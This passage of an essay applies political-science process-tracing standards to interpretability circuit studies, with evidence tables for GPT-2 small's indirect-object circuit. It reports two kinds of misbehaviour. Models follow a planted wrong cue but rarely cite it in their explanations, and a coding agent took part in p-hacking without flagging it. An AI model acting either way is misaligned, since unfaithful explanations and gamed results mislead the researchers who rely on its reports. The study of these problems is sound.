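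GPT-2 small can also be a useful second case, because it is so well studied that many of the analyst's choices are already fixed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) develops a measure of how models respond to ablation, using one family of factual tasks and four models about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small. It then tests the measure outside that setting, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Other researchers had already assigned roles to the heads, so the new study could not adjust the roles to suit its measure.

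After finding a circuit in GPT-2 small, an analyst would usually learn more by looking next at a model from another family than at GPT-2 Medium, which has a similar design and will probably give a similar result. This is particularly true if the analyst first writes down which stage is most likely to differ. If that model lacks the circuit, it is a deviant case, and the analyst can look for the condition that explains it, as Lijphart did with the Netherlands.

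## What would a circuit study held to these standards report?

Interpretability researchers have begun to write their own evidence standards, mostly since 2025. Barez and colleagues argue that standards are needed because different methods use incompatible metrics, and papers often present selected examples or behaviours on which a method does well. They propose comparing methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can understand the result. Most other proposals concern what an individual paper should report, and each would catch a different mistake.

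### Standards from within interpretability

Lin and Liu would add five requirements to conference submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching. A numbered section would list the assumptions behind the claim and the reasons for believing each one. Authors would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against each core assumption. They would explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

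A norm of listing assumptions would expose causal conclusions that go further than the experiment allows. For example, papers on sparse autoencoders often treat the features they find as a model's basic units. In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the earlier papers had listed this assumption, readers would have known which conclusions to reconsider. But authors can disclose an assumption without having good evidence for it.

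In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks for a matched control alongside every favourable result. The study examines whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the model read that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

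Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that encoded the cue, and tested whether changing it affected the explanation. In the strongest case it did, and by more than a random direction with similar geometry. This would normally seem convincing. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, that direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The standard counts only the difference:

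specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

If the real effect is 1, the specific effect is therefore between 0.24 and 0.39. The standard would detect a patch that changes the output regardless of what information it carries. When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established", since the model might use the cue in a way the experiment did not test. Passing the control is not conclusive either. One result in the fourth model passed, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts.

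*Polymorphism Is Rotation* sets numerical thresholds before the analysis so nobody can redefine success afterwards. It compares a small transformer that tracks nested brackets with a written specification of how the transformer works. Their outputs and weights must closely match, and the predicted effects of patching and ablation must correlate with the measured effects above 0.99. The transformer missed the threshold for outputs by a factor of 1.74 and met the other three.

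The paper acknowledges that those three passes are trivial. The specification came from the same transformer's weights, and the method for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. In the more meaningful comparison with separately trained transformers, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. A threshold fixed in advance is therefore useful only if a wrong explanation could fail to meet it.

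The Mechanistic Validity project grades claims instead of passing or failing them. Its page *Verdicts* defines five tiers, partly modelled on a system for rating medical evidence.

| Tier | Main requirement | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | A feature that seems to represent nouns, before anyone intervenes on it |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more damage than removing a random one of the same size | The indirect-object circuit, as first evaluated |
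| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour by itself and has much less effect on unrelated behaviour | The circuit for choosing a later year |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions support the same account | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| 5. Validated within scope | The account covers every component, makes a successful new prediction and has tested limits | A small network that does modular addition |

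The weakest kind of evidence determines the tier, so an excellent patching result can't compensate for an unreliable measurement. A claim can also be "disconfirmed", or "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several accounts equally well. For example, a circuit that completes code documentation might track variable names or copy from a fixed position, and *Verdicts* notes that nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish these two accounts.

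Assigning a circuit to a tier still requires judgment. The later-year circuit is in tier 3, although it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Tier 2 requires comparing the effect of removing the circuit with that of removing random heads. The indirect-object paper did not make this comparison, but Shi and colleagues later made a similar one.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask the broader question of what makes an explanation good. They draw on four perspectives from the philosophy of science and grade methods on several virtues, using a three-level scale. A method gets the highest grade for causal explanation if it explains the whole path from input to output, and a middle grade if it explains part of a network. Other virtues include unifying different observations and connecting them to general laws. These criteria would reveal when a study offers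 only a collection of separate explanations that each fit one prompt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, the approach that Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, applied to the card networks.

Lan and colleagues are more concerned with what happens after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. As an example of what readers of a paper alone can miss, they cite a LessWrong comment in which a researcher tested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The platform would also alert people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. It would need many active users, whom Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited.

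### Process-tracing checklists

Ricks and Liu divide a process-tracing study into seven steps and recommend completing the first five before collecting data. The circuit equivalents in this table are new.

| Step | Circuit equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1. State the main hypothesis and its rivals | State the proposed mechanism and other accounts of the same results |
| 2. Make a timeline | Put the components in order by layer and token position |
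| 3. Draw a causal graph | Draw which components affect which |
| 4. Identify what could have happened differently at each point | List the other signals each component could carry |
| 5. Say what outcome would have followed | Predict the output for each signal |
| 6. Look for evidence for the main hypothesis | Run the interventions that test the mechanism |
| 7. Look for evidence for the rivals | Run the interventions most likely to eliminate each rival |

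Ricks and Liu's example is a theory of why strong authoritarian parties sometimes allow democracy. In this theory, leaders do so when they expect to keep winning, see signs that the party's power has peaked, and choose democracy as a new source of legitimacy. In step 4, the researcher asks what else the leaders could have chosen, and in step 5, what would then have happened. Ricks and Liu stress that the answers only show historians what evidence to look for. A circuit analyst, by contrast, can run the alternatives and observe the outcomes.

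Circuit analysts would have trouble following the steps in order, because they often need experiments to find the components in the graph. They could explore on one set of prompts, complete the first five steps, and then run the decisive tests on new prompts.

Bennett and Checkel (2012) offer ten best practices in *Process Tracing*. Many resemble the proposals for interpretability: consider a wide range of explanations, treat them equally critically, look for biases in the sources, and work out what else must be true if an explanation is correct. They also want researchers to justify where to start tracing a process and when to stop collecting evidence. They suggest stopping when more of the same evidence is unlikely to change the conclusion.

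The last of Checkel and Bennett's ten practices is to accept that good process tracing can be inconclusive. They are less clear about how strictly to apply the list. In 2012 they wrote that some of the practices might not be relevant to a particular study, but in Checkel and Bennett (2014) they argue that future studies must explicitly address all ten. A study could follow both pieces of advice by briefly explaining why a practice does not apply.

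### An evidence table for one claim

Wang and colleagues concluded that the four S-inhibition heads steer the name movers more by the subject's position than by its name, which is one of the better-supported claims in the indirect-object study.

The next two tables set out the evidence for this claim. The results come from the original paper, but the rival explanations, predictions and test labels are new. Knowing the results made these easier to write, so the tables illustrate a format and add no independent support for the claim.

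| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from the subject mainly by signalling where it first appeared |
| Name rival | The heads mainly signal which name to avoid |
| Disruption rival | The heads carry neither signal, and inserting activations from another sentence merely disrupts later heads |
| Relation between explanations | The heads can signal both position and name, so the dispute with the name rival is about which matters more. The disruption rival excludes both signals. |
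| Scope | GPT-2 small's preference between two names, in sentences from 15 templates where only the subject appears twice |
| Dependence | The first five results share their heads, templates and patching method, so they are five settings of one experiment. The sixth shares the heads and method. Earlier patching results determined the choice of heads. |
| Not tested | The same replacements in other heads from the same layers, their effect on unrelated text, and how much of the effect on the answer passes through the three name movers |

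In each experiment, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on an altered sentence. Before the replacement, the logit difference, which is positive when the correct name has the higher logit, was about 3.55.

| Altered sentence | Position claim predicts | Name rival predicts | Disruption rival predicts | Result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position reversed, name intact | Negative | Still clearly positive | Near zero | −0.99 | Hoop, failed by the name rival |
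| Name reversed, position intact | Still clearly positive | Negative | Near zero | 1.77 | Hoop, failed by the name rival |
| Unrelated name, position intact | Still clearly positive | Near zero | Near zero | 2.45 | Hoop, failed by the name rival |
| Unrelated name, position reversed | Negative | Near zero | Near zero | −1.96 | Hoop, failed by the name rival |
| Both reversed | Strongly negative | Strongly negative | Near zero | −3.16 | Smoking gun for a specific signal of some kind |
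| Both intact, longer introduction | No change | No change | Lower | 3.57 | Hoop, failed by the disruption rival |

Position matters more than twice as much as the name, but reversing the name alone still removes half of the preference for the correct name. The results therefore support the claim that this preference depends mainly, but not only, on position.

The disruption rival fits the results poorly because disruption should weaken the model's preference, not reverse it. The last row is also useful evidence against disruption. Wang and colleagues ran that experiment to find out whether the heads signal the subject's absolute position in the sentence or its distance from the second mention. When they lengthened the introduction without changing that distance, the logit difference only went from 3.56 to 3.57, so activations from a different sentence are not disruptive in themselves. This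 control is fairly weak, however, because the heads' outputs may have been almost identical on the two sentences.

Eftekharizadeh's method can be applied to the name signal. With the position intact, substituting an unrelated name lowers the logit difference by 1.10, and substituting the other name in the sentence instead lowers it by a further 0.68. The second drop is clear evidence that the heads steer the model away from a particular name. The first is harder to interpret because it could come from losing the signal or from some disruption.

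The S-inhibition experiment also illustrates Lin and Liu's last requirement. When the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs, every later head could respond, including the backup and negative name movers. If these two groups produced much of the change in the answer, the claim that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers would be weaker, but the conclusion that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal would still hold.

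The claim probably belongs in tier 2 by the standards in *Verdicts*. The strongest evidence for it is that the replacements reversed the model's preference. The evidence for specificity is the weakest, because nobody checked what the same replacements do to unrelated text. A good next experiment would be to make the replacements in other heads from the same layers. If those also reversed the preference, the position signal would not be specific to the four heads.

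### What the standards would cost

Checklists can make weak work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one can give a "false sense of rigor", and want guidelines to be minimal and only one part of an evaluation. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill a section on assumptions with boilerplate, and rely on reviewers to recognise it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows how easily a checklist could mislead, because it could have reported success on three out of four thresholds without disclosing that there were trivial passes.

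An evidence table has a similar weakness, because its author chooses which rival explanations to include. It would be easy to test and reject the disruption rival while leaving out a more serious one. A sceptical colleague could choose at least one of the rivals, preferably before the decisive experiment.

Lan and colleagues use a hypothetical medical study to show what a thorough audit would involve. A hospital's model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors first define the behaviour and record the exact model, code and data. Next they read the altered descriptions to check that these still sound natural and make the model miss more urgent cases. They try to reproduce the patching results only after these checks. This much work makes sense when doctors will rely on the answer, but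 it would be excessive for an early hypothesis about GPT-2.

Strict standards could also discourage exploration. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only because an ablation surprised them, and a paper that reports such a surprise may not have a developed hypothesis to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses an earlier complaint that some interpretability research builds intuitions without producing refutable hypotheses. It says mechanistic work does better, but argues that many interpretations still lack a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, or clear criteria for success.

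Researchers can explore freely if they reserve some data for testing. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop and revise the methods, another to settle choices such as which layer to use, and a third for a single final analysis. Replacing an early method that failed during development did no harm because the final questions were still unused. *Verdicts* also allows exploratory findings, since a claim can enter the first tier without causal evidence. Mahale preregistered the entire analysis of the indirect-object task, which suited a study of well-established methods better than it would a search for new mechanisms.

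The additional experiments in the table above would take little work compared with what political scientists often do. Bennett and Checkel, for example, praise Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador, which took fifteen years.

### Process tracing in practice

Process tracing has a mixed record, and most of the studies held up as examples of it did not use the formal tests. Among the research examples in Collier's teaching exercises, only Andrew Bennett's explicitly uses the language of process tracing. Good researchers can evidently reason this way without a checklist, but it is less clear whether a checklist would help others do so.

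One of Collier's examples is a dispute over the 2000 American presidential election. Television networks wrongly called Florida for Al Gore while polls were still open in the western part of the state. John Lott used a regression analysis to argue that this discouraged George W. Bush's supporters and reduced his vote by at least 10,000. Henry Brady traced the steps by which the announcement could have affected voters and concluded that it had almost no effect. Brady relied heavily on quantitative data, as a circuit analyst would.

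Other disputes have been harder to settle. Nathaniel Beck dismissed Tannenwald's research on the nuclear taboo because it relied on policymakers' own accounts of their decisions. He thought these accounts could not reveal why nuclear weapons weren't used, and that the question was impossible to answer. Collier and two colleagues strongly disagreed. Both sides had read the same study, so they disagreed about what counts as evidence, which the four tests can't settle.

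*Geist in the Machine* (Magee 2026) has already applied process tracing to AI, but to logged dialogues between AI systems rather than to a network's internals. Language models played the tutor and the learner and judged the results. Instructing the tutor to treat the learner as an autonomous subject improved the tutor's performance by 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations across three models.

An AI agent, Claude Code, built and evaluated the tutor. Magee writes that the early work involved "p-hacking", or searching through many analyses for a favourable result, and that the agent followed instructions without suggesting a major correction. Lan and colleagues hope that AI agents will help audit interpretability claims, with people checking their output. Magee's experience suggests that those agents would need explicit instructions to look for p-hacking.

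Dialogue logs are more like a historian's archive than activations are, because they record what each participant wrote and in what order. A researcher can tell from them whether a tutor changed its approach after a learner objected, but perhaps not why. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the expert's supposed opinion strongly affected the models' answers but almost never appeared in their explanations, so a reader of the explanations alone would have missed the cause.
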